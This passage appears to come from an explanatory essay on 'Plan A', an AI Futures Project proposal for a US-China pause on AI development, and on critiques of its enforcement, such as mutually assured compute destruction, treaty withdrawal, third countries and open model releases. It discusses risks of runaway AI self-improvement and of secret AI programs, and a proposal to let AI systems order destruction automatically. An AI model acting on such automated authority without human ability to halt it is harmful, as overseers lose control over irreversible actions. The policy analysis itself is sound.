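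4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses again at about the level of the best human experts. Millions of these systems help researchers work out how to make more powerful AI safe.
5. Around 2040, once researchers trust the systems, governments hand them control of a few critical decisions and development continues towards superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project chose a limited pause partly because it doubts that any agreement will last. The hidden 1.5 percent of chips could also support a secret AI program, though the group expects such a program to need more than a decade to become dangerous. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's creators estimated about a 10 percent chance that a secret program's AI would match top human experts before 2040 without the program being detected.

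Compute would continue to grow during the agreement, so a race after its collapse could be much faster than one today. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year before the agreement would therefore take about 15 days in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and 14 hours in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

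Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival regularly sent them an encrypted message. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy what the violator had built. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim is to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal.

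Forethought doubts that a country would respond to cheating by destroying the cheater's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own in return. In Plan A, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35 percent, but the older chips they keep in storage, safe from attack, are split 8 to 80 in America's favour. If the United States cheated and both countries lost their data centres, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

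Forethought suggests that AI systems could order the destruction automatically as the danger grows. This would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop the response to a false alarm. Forethought prefers to begin by limiting chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could build more data centres later if the checks proved reliable, but they would be reluctant to destroy ones they already had.

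Some readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post would go further and dismantle the chip industry, which one of them thinks would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo's team replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A. But a hidden project with 100,000 chips would become more dangerous if nobody else was making progress.

### Why a state might leave anyway

Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it doesn't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as its power and leaders change. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would least want to concede. An agreement that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and better inspections would not resolve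 this conflict.

The AI Futures Project's plan offers a partial answer by giving members reasons to stay, including shared technology and rapid economic growth, and by trying to take away what they gained if they leave. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War, instead of a treaty that both sides sign and then implement alone. The comparison also supports Friedman, because that alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat removed its shared purpose.

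Friedman cites the project's estimate that its agreement would have a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, or 23 percent over a four-year presidential term.

Ordinary disagreements could cause some of these failures. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue until Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan goes into great detail about destroying data centres but has no procedure for settling such a dispute. One of the plan's creators replied that case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present race and that the team would welcome a better procedure. But a government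 would probably want to know the procedure before it moved its data centres within a rival's reach.

### Elections, treaties and withdrawal

Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections and probably a change of leadership in China, where Xi is 73. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and a 1999 treaty banning nuclear tests won only 48 votes. A president can avoid a Senate vote with an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but Donald Trump abandoned that agreement in 2018.

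Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, and Trump did the same with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. A domestic law would be harder to undo, since Congress would have to repeal it. Friedman wants such laws, along with narrow first steps and concessions that each side can reverse. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching MIRI's full agreement in stages. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

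A withdrawal clause can prevent a member from using the agreement to prepare for a race. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea operated its main nuclear reactor for years while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement could require a year's notice, during which inspectors would stay and the departing country could not train larger models. A government determined to race might ignore these terms, but expelling the inspectors would give its rival an early and clear warning.

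### Third countries and open models

The two powers could not control the chip supply alone. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make things the industry needs, and Friedman expects them to demand security guarantees, exemptions or money in return. Canada and Mongolia would have to accept foreign data centres that another country had promised to bomb. Plan A offers other countries a share of the wealth and access to AI, but little say in the rules.

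Export controls already face this problem. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating whether chips bought by Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, reached China. The November rule adds countries to the controls, but Washington still needs their governments' help to find out who uses the chips.

A third country with its own frontier AI would also complicate deterrence. Forethought gives the example of Europe catching up. Some of Europe's data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country could disable all of them. If China and Europe broke the agreement together, the United States could not stop them.

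Openly released models would create another gap, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A country outside the agreement could train the model further, and one reader warned in the discussion of *AI 2040* that the research Plan A makes public could show that country how. Plan A would ban the open release of new advanced models, though one of its creators has since said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. That is plausible for a race to superintelligence, in which a secret project would have far less compute than the monitored ones, but less plausible for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which might need only one capable model and a few chips. China would probably resist the ban, since its companies publish many of the best downloadable models and use them to win users abroad.
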